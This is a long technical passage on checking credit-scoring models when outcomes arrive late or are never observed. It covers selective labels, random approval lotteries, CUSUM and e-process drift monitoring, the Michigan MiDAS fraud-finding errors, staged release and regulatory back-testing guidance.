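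There is also little evidence that the available tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and nine reported tests in live use.

Naveed and colleagues recommend checking these substitute signals against real outcomes when they come in, using cases that raised no alarm as well as cases that did. The lender could do this with its 2026 cohorts:

| | More defaults than forecast | Defaults as forecast |
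|---|---|---|
| An alarm in the month of lending | 1 | 2 |
| No alarm | 2 | 7 |

One of the lender's three alarms was justified. When the lender also counts the months without an alarm, it can see that its checks missed two of the three bad cohorts, and that cohorts without an alarm went wrong almost as often as cohorts with one. Twelve cohorts are too few to show whether an alarm predicts a bad cohort, and the lender can't complete the table until the last of them matures in December 2027.

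## Outcomes that are never observed

By the end of December 2027, the hypothetical lender will know the 12-month result of all 24,000 loans it made in 2026. It will not know whether the 36,000 applicants it refused that year would have repaid, because it never lent to them. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for this problem, in which the decision determines which cases have an outcome. Similarly, a judge can learn whether a defendant would skip trial only by releasing them.

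Prati and de Faria express the difference between a late outcome and a missing one in a short formula. The outcome of case k is available at time t if both factors on the right equal 1:

O<sub>k</sub>(t) = 1[k + Δ<sub>k</sub> ≤ t] × A<sub>k</sub>

Here k is also the time of the decision, Δ<sub>k</sub> is the delay, and A<sub>k</sub> is 1 if an outcome ever arrives. Waiting raises the first factor to 1 but doesn't change the second. For this lender, A<sub>k</sub> is 1 for everyone it approves and 0 for everyone it refuses. If it approved a random share b of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, A<sub>k</sub> would be 1 for them too. Prati and de Faria call this random auditing and point out that nobody can validate a correction for the refused cases if b = 0.

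### How a wrong refusal stays hidden

Suppose that 600 of the 3,000 applicants the lender refuses each month are freelancers. The model puts their risk of default at 30%, above the 10% cut-off, so the lender refuses them all, though only 5% would default. Of the 2,000 borrowers it approves, 100 default, as predicted. The cohort curves match the forecast, the early indicators look normal, and the model is well calibrated on every loan the lender can check. Yet the lender turns away 570 good borrowers a month, and it could do so for decades without any of these measures showing a problem.

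Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the permitted settings allow. In their example, everyone would repay, but the model accepts only the 10% of applicants who have a certain feature. They all repay, so retraining raises the feature's weight to its maximum. If everyone's outcomes were observed, the best weight would be zero. The example is contrived, since their tiny model cannot represent everyone repaying, but it shows that missing outcomes can cause this error without drift or any reaction from applicants.

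Checks for discrimination can fail in the same way. One common test compares the share of good borrowers that a lender approves in each group. Suppose it approves 90% of the good borrowers over 30 and 20% of those under 30. The lender learns outcomes only for people it approved, so if it calculates the shares only from known outcomes, it gets 100% for both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the measured gap is then zero whatever the true gap is.

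### Guessing the missing outcomes

Lenders have long used *reject inference*, which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the estimates to the training data. In its simplest form, the lender trains a model on approved loans and uses it to predict the outcomes of the refused ones. If the model is right about the 2,400 refused applicants who are not freelancers, about 24% of whom would default, it predicts 750 defaults among all 3,000. That total includes 180 defaults among the 600 freelancers, of whom only 30 would actually default. The next version is trained on these predictions and repeats the error.

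Some lenders multiply the predicted rates by a factor such as 1.3 because they assume refused applicants are riskier than approved ones with similar scores. A factor of 1.3 would raise the freelancers' rate from 30% to 39%. Other lenders give extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants.

Reweighting of this kind requires two assumptions. The first is that, among applicants with the same recorded inputs, the refused would default as often as the approved. This fails if a branch manager refuses people for unrecorded reasons. The second, called *overlap*, is that the lender has approved some applicants similar to each kind it refused. An automatic cut-off satisfies the first assumption, since only recorded inputs affect the decision, but violates the second because nobody on the wrong side of the cut-off gets a loan. The lender therefore has to extrapolate from the applicants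 it approved.

In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications to Lending Club from 2012. Nearly half of them, 180,903, had a recorded credit score below 660. None of those led to a loan, so they had no repayment outcome to observe.

Some refused applicants borrow elsewhere, and a credit bureau can sometimes supply their repayment records. These records are better than guesses, but they cover only people whom another lender accepted, and they reflect that lender's terms.

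### Comparing lenient and strict deciders

When people make the decisions, the more lenient ones approve cases that others would refuse, which provides some of the missing outcomes. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a method called *contraction* that uses these differences. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of another 100. To test a model, a researcher takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, removes the 20 whom the model considers riskiest, and counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to appear in court. The researcher then compares that count with the number who failed to appear among the strict judge's 70, whose outcomes are also known.

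The method requires cases to be assigned at random or nearly so, as most applicants at the British lender were through blind rotation. It also can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because that judge has already removed ten people, perhaps for reasons visible only in the courtroom.

When an automated system makes every lending decision, there is no lenient loan officer whose approvals supply the missing outcomes. If the lender relaxes its cut-off for one month, it gets outcomes for applicants just beyond the old cut-off, but it gets them for the freelancers at 30% only if it relaxes the cut-off that far.

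### Bounds instead of a single answer

Instead of guessing, a lender can calculate the range of default rates that its data allow. If it assumes nothing about the 3,000 refused applicants, anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted, so the default rate for all 5,000 applicants is between 2% and 62%, a range that is correct but too wide to be much use.

Mansouri narrows the range with a limit, Γ, on how far the odds of default may differ between approved and refused applicants who have the same inputs. If the approved ones default with probability p, the refused ones default with a probability between

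p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp)

With p = 5% and Γ = 3, the range is 1.7% to 13.6%. With Γ = 1, the two groups behave identically, as reweighting assumes. The lender can't determine the right Γ from approved loans, so it has to defend its choice on other grounds.

Mansouri used this approach to compare three models by their worst errors, the average loss over the worst 5% of predictions (lower is better). On issued loans alone, a logistic regression that gave defaults double weight did best, at 0.661. On all applicants, with Γ = 1 and a good deal of extrapolation, it did worst:

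| Model | Estimated tail loss, all applicants |
|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.733 |
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression with double weight on defaults | 0.813 |

Nobody can check these figures, because the refused applicants never got the loans. So Mansouri also took loans with known results, hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, and tried to rank the models from the rest. When the method allowed for the selection that had taken place, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided. When it assumed no selection, it ranked all 120 pairs across two definitions of the tail but got 16 wrong. An overseer who must approve a model is better off with the version that sometimes gives no ranking.

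Bounds can occasionally settle a question. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether some other rule would be more accurate for each of two groups without widening the gap in their approval rates. They fill in the missing outcomes in the way that most favours the current rule. For the hypothetical lender, this means assuming that every refused applicant would have defaulted, so no refusal counts as an error. That leaves 100 errors in 5,000 decisions, or 2%. If only 600 of the refused would have defaulted, the other 2,400 refusals are errors too, and the error rate is 50%.

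If a better rule exists even under the flattering assumption, then a single rule improves accuracy for both groups whatever the missing outcomes are, which would be a strong finding against a lender. However, the method requires some known outcomes, good and bad, for every kind of applicant. A lender that applies a fixed cut-off to the same inputs can't meet this requirement, because it never observes outcomes for the kinds of applicants it rejects. The paper is also a preliminary draft and does not yet apply the method to real data.

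In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues assume instead that similar applicants have similar risks. If borrowers just inside the cut-off default at 10%, and a drop of 50 points in credit score can change the risk by at most 10 percentage points, then a refused applicant 50 points lower has at most a 20% risk. Their method trains the model to perform as well as possible in the worst case that these limits allow. In a simulation of lending with 100,000 observations in each of 400 rounds, it stayed closer than any other method tested to the model a lender would have trained with every outcome available. A method that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost the same as training on the latest accepted applicants alone.

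The researchers gave their method the correct limit on how fast risk changes. They acknowledge that a real lender couldn't learn this limit from approved loans, and in an appendix they estimate it from a small group of randomly accepted applicants.

### Approving a few refused applicants at random

Random approval gives the lender outcomes for the very people its model refuses. Each month the software draws 60 of the 3,000 by lottery and approves them on the usual terms. Each had a 2% chance, so each stands for 1/0.02 = 50 refused applicants. This number is the *inverse-probability weight*. Suppose 12 of the 60 default within a year:

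| Model's decision | Applicants | Known outcomes | Weight | Defaults seen | Estimated defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Refuse | 3,000 | 60 | 50 | 12 | 600 |
| All | 5,000 | 2,060 | | 112 | 700 |

The estimated default rate for refused applicants is 600/3,000, or 20%. The standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8/60, about 5 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 10% to 30%. The model predicted 25% for this group, which is within that range, so one month's lottery isn't enough to show that prediction was wrong.

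A year of lotteries can reveal the model's error about freelancers. Of 720 randomly chosen borrowers, about 144 will be freelancers. The model predicts that 43 of them will default, but at the true rate only about seven will. Chance moves a count of 43 by only five or six, so the lender would have clear evidence of an error that it could never have seen in its ordinary loans. It has to look at freelancers separately, because an average over all refused applicants would hide most of the difference.

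The lender could vary the odds, giving the 1,000 applicants nearest the cut-off a chance of 1 in 20 and the other 2,000 a chance of 1 in 200. It would still make 60 loans and would learn more about the people it might realistically accept. But each of the ten loans in the second group would have a weight of 200, so a single default there would move the estimate for all refused applicants by almost 7 percentage points. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling every version of its decision system that a lender has used, so that an applicant whom an earlier version might well have approved no longer has an approval chance near zero.

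Choosing cases deliberately can be far more efficient than choosing them at random. In the test with hidden outcomes, Mansouri revealed about 16% of them, starting with those that affected the bounds most, and removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty. Choosing at random removed 16% of it. However, those outcomes already existed, whereas a lender can obtain one for a refused applicant only by making the loan.

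### What the lottery costs, and whom

The 12 early defaults cost $8,500 each, or $102,000 in total. Suppose another six borrowers default in the second or third year, at a cost of $4,500 each, and the other 42 each pay about $1,950 in interest. The lender then loses about $47,000 a month, or $565,000 for a year of lotteries, before funding and staff costs.

The lender's potential gain is much larger. If it approved 600 freelancers a month, with a 5% default rate in the first year and 6% after that, interest would exceed losses by roughly $620,000 per monthly cohort, again before funding and staff costs. One such cohort would make up for the whole year of lotteries, and twelve would bring in more than $7 million. But if the model had been right about everyone it refused, the lender would have spent the money only to confirm that. Smaller loans would cost less, but a borrower who can repay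 $2,000 may not be able to repay $10,000, so the lender would no longer be measuring whether applicants can repay the larger loan.

The harder objection is that the lender expects a quarter of these people to default. They asked for the loan, but they don't know that the model rated them too risky, and a default stays on an American credit report for seven years. Leaving the model's predictions about freelancers untested also does harm, since the lender goes on refusing them. The two harms aren't equivalent, though, because an unaffordable loan leaves the borrower worse off than a refusal would have.

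The lender can exclude applicants from the lottery if their income plainly doesn't cover the instalments. They then have no chance of approval, so weighting can't account for them and the estimate covers only the remaining applicants. The lender can also tell borrowers approved by lottery that they are part of a test and promise not to report a default. This is kinder, but it may change whether they repay. A payment company has an easier choice because it can bear the losses itself when it lets through a random few of the payments it would have blocked.

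### Fraud findings in Michigan

Some decisions can be checked by investigating facts that already exist. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, MiDAS, find benefit claimants guilty of fraud without human review. The system searched for mismatches between what claimants and employers reported. According to the plaintiffs in the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, it spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly over the weeks, so someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter appeared to have hidden income while claiming benefits. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. The penalty could reach four times the benefits, plus interest.

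A finding of fraud has no later event, like a loan default, that could prove it wrong. A finding stood unless the claimant appealed, so anyone who counted unchallenged findings as correct would have thought the system accurate. Appeals and lawsuits revealed the errors. After a review, the agency announced in August 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff were involved. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

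The success rate of appeals would have been a poor estimate of the error rate, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. A random sample avoids this bias. If staff had checked 100 randomly chosen automatic findings by hand in the first months, and the error rate was 85%, they would have found about 85 mistakes, give or take seven.

### When the action changes the outcome

Even when an outcome is observed, the lender's own action may have caused it. Suppose the model predicts a 9% default risk for each of 200 approved borrowers, and the lender therefore charges them 24% interest instead of 12%. Their monthly instalment rises from $332 to $392. If 18 of them default, the prediction looks right, even though the higher instalment may have caused some of the defaults.

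The notation of *potential outcomes* shows what may be wrong with this. Let Y(a) be 1 if a borrower would default under action a, and 0 if not. Each borrower has one value for every possible action, but the lender sees only Y = Y(A), where A is the action it took. The 200 borrowers might consist of these groups:

| Borrowers | Y(12% interest) | Y(24% interest) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
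| 182 | 0 | 0 |

At the lower rate, 12 borrowers (6%) would have defaulted. The higher rate caused the other six defaults, which helped confirm the prediction that had led the lender to charge it. The same notation covers refused applicants, for whom the lender never sees Y under any kind of loan. Mansouri therefore fixes one action, such as issuing the loan, before comparing models, because otherwise the models would be predicting different quantities.

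A warning can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose the model flags 100 borrowers with a 50% risk of default, staff call them and arrange smaller instalments, and only 20 default. Anyone who compares warnings with outcomes will count 80 false alarms, although 30 of those are defaults that the calls prevented. If the lender retrains the model on these results without recording the calls, the new version will rate such borrowers at 20%, staff will stop calling them, and 50 in every 100 will default.

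Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that introducing a predictive system is a change of policy, and that its owner should judge it by its effect on outcomes. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. If a system correctly warns that a student will drop out, and the resulting advice keeps the student enrolled, the warning looks wrong afterwards. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested little or no effect. When warnings don't change whether students drop out, acting on them doesn't reduce their apparent accuracy.

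Applicants react to a model too. Once people learn that low card balances help, some will move debt to where the lender can't see it. Research on *performative prediction* studies models that change the population they are used on. If the population reacts only mildly and some technical conditions hold, repeated retraining settles on a *stable* model, one that is best for the population it has produced. A stable model can still be far from the best one available, and Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining with selective labels may never reach a stable model.

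To separate its own influence from the borrower's risk, the lender has to leave some actions to chance. The weights from the lottery then work for any action a:

average of Y(a) ≈ (1/n) × sum of Y<sub>i</sub> / P(A<sub>i</sub> = a | X<sub>i</sub>), over the cases that received a

A lender that calls flagged borrowers might leave a random 20 out of 100 without a call. If 10 of those 20 default, and 16 of the 80 who were called do, the calls cut the default rate from 50% to 20%, an estimated drop of 30 points, give or take about 24. Calls would have prevented around six of the ten defaults in the uncalled group, so the lender has a reason to end the test once the answer is clear.

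The log therefore has to cover every action that could affect repayment, including those taken long after approval. For each call, payment holiday or price change, the lender records the date, the warning that prompted it, the options considered and the probability of each. The lender must record the same details for eligible borrowers who got nothing. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether a borrower was left out by chance or because a staff member decided not to call.

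## Deciding when a difference is real and what to do

If the hypothetical lender expects 100 defaults from a cohort and counts 120, the model may have become worse or the extra defaults may be due to chance. The launch record should include a rule for distinguishing the two, written before the lender knows the count.

### What one mature cohort can show

Suppose for now that defaults are independent, so one borrower's default doesn't make another's more likely. With 2,000 loans and a true default rate of 5%, the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 9.7. A one-sided 5% test puts the alarm limit 1.645 standard deviations above the expected count, at 116. If the model is sound, about one cohort in twenty will still cross that limit by chance.

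If the true rate is 6%, the count averages 120, with a standard deviation of 10.6, and exceeds 116 about 65% of the time. This percentage is the test's *power*. Pooling several mature cohorts raises it, but the lender keeps lending while it waits:

| Mature cohorts | Expected defaults | Alarm limit | Average count at 6% | Power | Loans made since the first cohort | Extra defaults among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
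| 1 | 100 | 116 | 120 | 65% | 24,000 | 240 |
| 2 | 200 | 223 | 240 | 88% | 26,000 | 260 |
| 3 | 300 | 328 | 360 | 96% | 28,000 | 280 |

At $8,500 each, 240 extra defaults cost about $2 million, and the lender has taken on that loss before its first good chance to detect the rise. Testing the January loans at month 6 instead, again at the 5% level, would detect it only about 30% of the time. The launch record's stricter limit of 44 defaults at that age would detect it about 3% of the time, so that limit is useful only for catching much larger faults.

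Smaller changes take far longer to find. The lender needs about 3,100 mature loans to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6%, but 12,100, or six cohorts, for a rise from 5% to 5.5%.

### Defaults that move together

Defaults are not independent, because a wave of layoffs hits many borrowers at once. Banks often describe this with a one-factor model, in which each borrower's fortunes combine a shared economic factor with private luck. The *asset correlation*, ρ, sets the weight of the shared factor. Tasche (2003), in *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, gives the alarm limit for a large portfolio with predicted default rate p:

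limit = Φ((√ρ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.95) + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)) / √(1 − ρ))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Tasche suggests that ρ = 5% suits Germany. With that value and p = 5%, the limit is a default rate of 9.5%, or about 190 defaults instead of 116. The chance of detecting a rise to 6%, which is now the average over good and bad years, falls from 65% to about 11%. Pooling three neighbouring cohorts hardly helps, because economic conditions are almost the same for all three. Even with ρ = 1%, the limit is about 140 defaults and the chance of detecting the rise is about 20%.

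A lender that ignores the correlation and keeps its limit at 116 would get a false alarm from about 31% of cohorts. Simulations by Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, gave similar results. The ordinary test rejected a sound model 27% of the time with 1,000 borrowers and 35% with 5,000. When they applied the test to European banks' loans to small and medium-sized companies, it flagged default predictions as too low for 16.7% of the exposure. Allowing for correlation between borrowers and from year to year cut that to about 3%. They had to assume the correlations because eight years of data were too few to estimate them, so the true share could lie anywhere between the two figures.

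One of the flagged groups held about €29 billion of loans. The bank had predicted a default rate of 1.54%, and 166 of 9,493 borrowers (1.75%) defaulted. A prediction 0.036 percentage points higher would have passed. An alarm should therefore show how far the portfolio is over its limit, since a large portfolio can exceed it by an amount that barely matters.

Wider limits, however, miss more real differences. *Validation of Default Probabilities* quotes the Basel Committee's 2005 conclusion that tests which allow for correlation detect only "relatively obvious cases" of miscalibration, which is consistent with the 11% above.

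### Why monthly checks add up

The lender runs a new test each month as another cohort matures. Even if defaults are independent, tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>) of raising at least one false alarm within a year, and an 84% chance within three years. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, simulated 36 monthly checks of a sound risk model with ordinary 95% intervals. All 36 intervals contained the true value in only about 15% of the runs. Dividing the permitted error by 36 raised that share to roughly 95%, but it made the intervals 50% to 70% wider. This correction also works only if the lender knows in advance how many checks it will make.

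### The cumulative-sum chart

A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, accumulates small excesses that no single test would catch. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page. The lender would run it like this:

1. It chooses the smallest rise worth catching, here from 5% to 6%.
2. It takes a reference value halfway between the two expected counts, 110.
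3. When a cohort matures, it adds the cohort's defaults minus 110 to a running total.
4. If the total falls below zero, it resets the total to zero.
5. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds 15.

| Cohort | Defaults | Defaults minus 110 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 96 | −14 | 0 |
| 4 | 115 | +5 | 5 |
| 5 | 116 | +6 | 11 |
| 6 | 115 | +5 | 16 (alarm) |

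None of the last three cohorts exceeds 116, so testing each cohort separately would have flagged none of them. The reset in step 4 prevents good cohorts from offsetting later bad ones.

If defaults are independent, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about once every nine years and detects a rise to 6% after a little over two mature cohorts on average. Separate monthly tests detect the rise after about one and a half cohorts, but they give a false alarm about every 20 months. The CUSUM is therefore the better choice in a stable economy. In a recession, several cohorts in a row have high default rates, and the chart adds them up as if they were independent evidence against the model.

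### Bets that stay valid at any stopping time

A CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm. An *e-process* instead limits the chance of ever giving one, however often the lender looks. It works like a series of bets. The lender starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the default rate is 6%, not 5%. Each mature cohort with x defaults multiplies the stake by

(0.06/0.05)<sup>x</sup> × (0.94/0.95)<sup>2,000 − x</sup>

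A cohort with 100 defaults multiplies the stake by 0.15, one with 110 leaves it about the same, and one with 120 multiplies it by 7.3. If the true rate is 5% or lower, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the lender can't expect to make money. A result Jean Ville published in 1939 shows that the chance of a $1 stake ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20. Two cohorts with 120 defaults each would together turn $1 into $53 and set off the alarm.

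This simple version is slow to detect a change after a long good period. After twelve cohorts with 100 defaults each, the stake is less than a billionth of a dollar, and it takes about 13 bad cohorts to reach $20. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) divides the dollar among many bets with different starting dates. The bet that starts with cohort τ gets 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of it, and these shares add up to $1, so the 5% guarantee still holds. The bet that starts with cohort 13 gets 1/182 of a dollar and needs only four or five bad cohorts to reach $20. Bets that start later get smaller shares, so later changes take longer to detect. *E-detectors* (2022) notes that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

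A lender can avoid that growth by accepting an occasional false alarm, as with the CUSUM. The CUSUM is in effect a bet that restarts with $1 whenever the stake drops below $1. Its limit of 15 defaults corresponds to a stake of about $20.

Farran tested the method on artificial data in 10,000 runs. It gave a false alarm in 3.8% of them and took 77 observations on average to detect a sudden change. An older detector called ADWIN did better on both counts, with 0.9% and 27 observations, although it has no guarantee for unlimited monitoring. The Page-Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM, gave false alarms in 99.6% of runs at its default settings, so a lender needs to check any limit taken from a software package against its own data. Farran's method also detects only changes in calibration, so it misses a model that was wrong from its first day and can raise an alarm when a model improves.

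*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a similar guarantee holds for late outcomes if the delay doesn't depend on the outcome. Loans don't meet this condition because defaults arrive months before good results. The lender must therefore bet on whole cohorts of the same age, because betting on each result as it arrived would produce winnings from early defaults even when the model was sound.

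### WATCH and its experiments

The bets above use only the number of defaults. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bets on how unusual each new prediction error is. It ranks the error among errors on older cases with known outcomes and turns the rank into a number p between 0 and 1, where a small p means an unusually large error. If nothing has changed, every value of p is equally likely. A bet on small values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, so a p of 0.02 multiplies it by 1.48 and a p of 0.9 by 0.6. If the alarm is raised when the stake reaches c, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1/c.

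A harmless change in the kind of applicants would also set off this alarm, so WATCH runs a second series of bets on the inputs alone. When those bets detect a shift, WATCH gives more weight to the older cases that resemble the new ones, and the main bets test whether errors are still unusual after this reweighting. An alarm from the main bets alone suggests concept drift, while alarms from both suggest a covariate shift too large for reweighting to handle.

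In a test on medical spending data, the standard method without weights raised needless alarms after a harmless shift, and WATCH didn't. Prinster and colleagues then introduced harmful changes and counted the cases each method needed to detect them, averaged over 200 runs:

| Data | WATCH | Same bets without weights | Earlier method that tracks errors directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
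| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

The weights therefore reduced needless alarms but didn't speed up detection. The gap between WATCH and the earlier method also largely disappeared when the researchers allowed occasional false alarms and used the earlier method's online version, which was slightly faster than WATCH on the bicycle data.

For the lender, 190 cases are three days of loans, but their outcomes would still take a year to arrive. These tests predicted quantities, whereas a default is a rare yes-or-no event, so the numbers may not apply to defaults. If new kinds of applicants arrive just as risks change, both series of bets can raise an alarm, and under the rule, the change would be attributed to the applicants alone. Earlier versions of the paper also left out a condition of the theory, that new cases may depend on past ones but not on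 their order. Prinster and colleagues have since added it and report that their experiments are unaffected. A lender whose latest model picks its next borrowers may not meet that condition.

### Separating the model from the economy

If a recession raises everyone's risk, WATCH correctly reports concept drift, but that doesn't tell the lender whether another model would have done better. To find out, the lender can keep last year's model running on a random share of applications, so that both models face the same economy. If the current models' loans default at 6% and the older model's at 5%, the chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

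| Share decided by the older model | One month of loans | Three months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 28% | 68% |
| 25% | 22% | 44% | 91% |
| 50% | 25% | 52% | 96% |

The lender can do much better by tossing a coin only when the models disagree. Suppose they differ on 450 of the month's 5,000 applicants, and each would approve 225 whom the other would refuse. If the current model's 20 extra defaults all come from its choices among these applicants, its 225 might default at 14% and the older model's at 5%. With the coin toss, about 112 from each group get loans, and one month of loans is enough to detect the difference about 75% of the time. The comparison can't detect an error that both models share.

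Both groups also have to reach the same age before the lender compares them. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) points out that a treatment can change which outcomes have arrived by a given date. If one model's borrowers default sooner but no more often, that model looks worse at month 6 but not at month 12.

Xu proposes a way to separate the two without an experiment. The method takes the number of events in a month as given and tests only which loans they fell on. A change that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor alters how many events occur but not the pattern of loans they fall on. On Freddie Mac mortgages from 2004 to 2015, where the outcome was early repayment rather than default, a test of the overall level flagged all six models, but the main test of the link between score and outcome flagged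 only one. This suggests that five models needed their overall levels adjusted and one needed a review. The method is slow, however. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, a related version took a median of 45 months to detect a severe weakening of the link. A recession that hit some borrowers much harder than others would also register as a fault in the model.

### An order of diagnosis

After an alarm, the lender should start with the explanations that are quickest to check and that would spoil every later check. Suppose the first three cohorts of 2026 produce 360 defaults against 300 expected:

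| Possible cause | What the lender checks | Finding | Share of the 60 extra defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | Loan counts, broken links, duplicates, input units | Six refinanced loans counted twice | 6 |
| Changed label | The same raw events under the original outcome definition | No difference | 0 |
| Changed applicants | The model's forecast for the people who actually borrowed | 312 defaults, not 300 | 12 |
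| Economy | Loans from earlier models over the same months | 10% more defaults than forecast | 31 |
| Model | What remains, by version and by group of borrowers | Within chance variation of about 18 | 11 |

A data fault shows up as a mismatch with an outside record, such as the bank's payout total. If the raw events are right but the count changes when the lender applies the old definition or reporting rule, the label has changed. If the count stays the same, the lender compares default rates within bands of predicted risk. Rates that match the forecast in every band mean the mix of applicants has changed, while higher rates suggest that the cause is the economy or the model.

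We can tell those two apart by checking loans that older models approved, which a faulty new version can't affect. In the example, the older loans should have produced about 2,200 defaults over the period, so a 10% excess is far more than chance would produce. The excess of 60 was real, but it isn't evidence against the model.

A *wrong target* comes last because it can exist without triggering any alarm on 12-month defaults. Only losses over the full three years can reveal it. A mismatch in cohorts from several model versions suggests that the problem is the target rather than any one model.

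### Responses that suit the delay

| Cause | Response |
|---|---|
| Data fault | Repair the feed and rescore the affected applicants |
| Changed label | Restate the old and new cohorts under one definition |
| Changed applicants | Cap lending to the new group until its loans mature |
| Economy | Recalibrate, and tighten the cut-off if necessary |
| Model | Roll back to the older version |
| Wrong target | Lend less to the affected group while building a new target |

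An *exposure cap* limits how much the lender can lose before it learns anything. If it will risk $1 million on students, fears a default rate 5 points above the forecast and waits 12 months, the monthly cap is

$1,000,000 / (12 × 0.05 × $8,500) = 196 loans

If the lender capped loans to students at about 200 a month instead of 1,000, a doubling of their default risk from 5% to 10% would cause 120 extra defaults in a year instead of 600. The lender would still have about an 85% chance of noticing the increase when the first 200 loans mature. If the risk had not risen, the cap would cost the lender the profit on 800 good loans a month.

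*Staged release* applies the same idea to a new model. The new version might decide 10% of applications for three months, 30% for the next three and 60% for the following six. It would then approve 9,600 loans in its first year instead of 24,000, and if its default rate is one percentage point higher, there would be 96 extra defaults instead of 240. The lender moves to each stage only if early indicators look normal. These indicators reveal only large faults, because just six of the first month's 200 borrowers should be 30 days overdue at month 3. Staging also conflicts with monthly releases, because twelve versions would be on trial at once and each would get a tiny share of the applications.

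*Recalibration* keeps the ranking of applicants but changes their predicted risk. If the odds of default are 1.2 times the forecast for everyone, the lender multiplies all the predicted odds by 1.2. An applicant whose predicted probability of default was 8.5% then scores 10% and no longer passes the cut-off, so recalibrating tightens lending even if the cut-off stays the same.

A *rollback* works only if the older version can still run and still suits the applicants. It doesn't help if the cause is a recession, and a version from before the student website was built without data on student loans.

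### False alarms and waiting

Suppose a sound new model prevents five defaults a month compared with the old one, saving $42,500, while a faulty one causes 20 extra, costing $170,000. If p is the chance that the new model is faulty, rolling it back saves money on average when p × $170,000 exceeds (1 − p) × $42,500, which happens when p is above 20%.

How far an alarm raises that chance depends on the test. If one model in ten is faulty to begin with, then after an alarm:

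| Source of the alarm | Alarm if faulty | Alarm if sound | Chance that the model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cohort, limit 116, independent defaults | 65% | 5% | 59% |
| One cohort, limit 116, ρ = 5% | 46% | 31% | 14% |
| One cohort, limit 190, ρ = 5% | 11% | 5% | 20% |
| One month of coin tosses between two models | 75% | 5% | 63% |

When defaults are correlated, a decision to roll back should rest on the random comparison with an older model, not on a high default count from one cohort. That comparison justifies the trouble of keeping the older model in service.

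The 20% threshold applies only if the lender can reverse its decision next month. If it has to wait a year for evidence that clears the new model, a needless rollback costs twelve times $42,500, or $510,000. Waiting three months for more cohorts costs the same amount if the model is faulty, so the threshold rises to 50%. Upstart incurred such costs in 2025, when its model overreacted and cut approvals during a quarter with more than two million applications, the most in over three years. If an alarm is doubtful, the lender can first cap new loans, which it can undo within a day, and roll back the model only if stronger evidence arrives.

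## What regulators require to be kept and checked

Lenders keep old model versions and decision records partly because supervisors ask for them. American bank supervisors had detailed guidance on this from 2011 until April 2026, when they replaced it with a shorter and looser text. The European Union, by contrast, now requires logging and monitoring by law, but these duties do not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

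### Early warnings in the older American guidance

Two bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), asked banks in their joint *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) to review each model at least once a year and to compare its forecasts with actual outcomes. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The comparison, called *back-testing*, had to match the model's forecast horizon, so a model that predicts default within 12 months needs 12 months of outcomes.

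The OCC (2011) said that banks should back-test models with long forecast horizons but, because the data take so long to accumulate, should also evaluate those models over shorter periods. It wanted "early warning" metrics that start "very shortly after model introduction", along with an analysis of trends over time. It called these tools "very important complements" to back-testing and said they could not replace it. The hypothetical lender would therefore check its early indicators at month 3 and its cohort curve at month 6, and would still have to count the defaults at month 12 even if both had looked fine.

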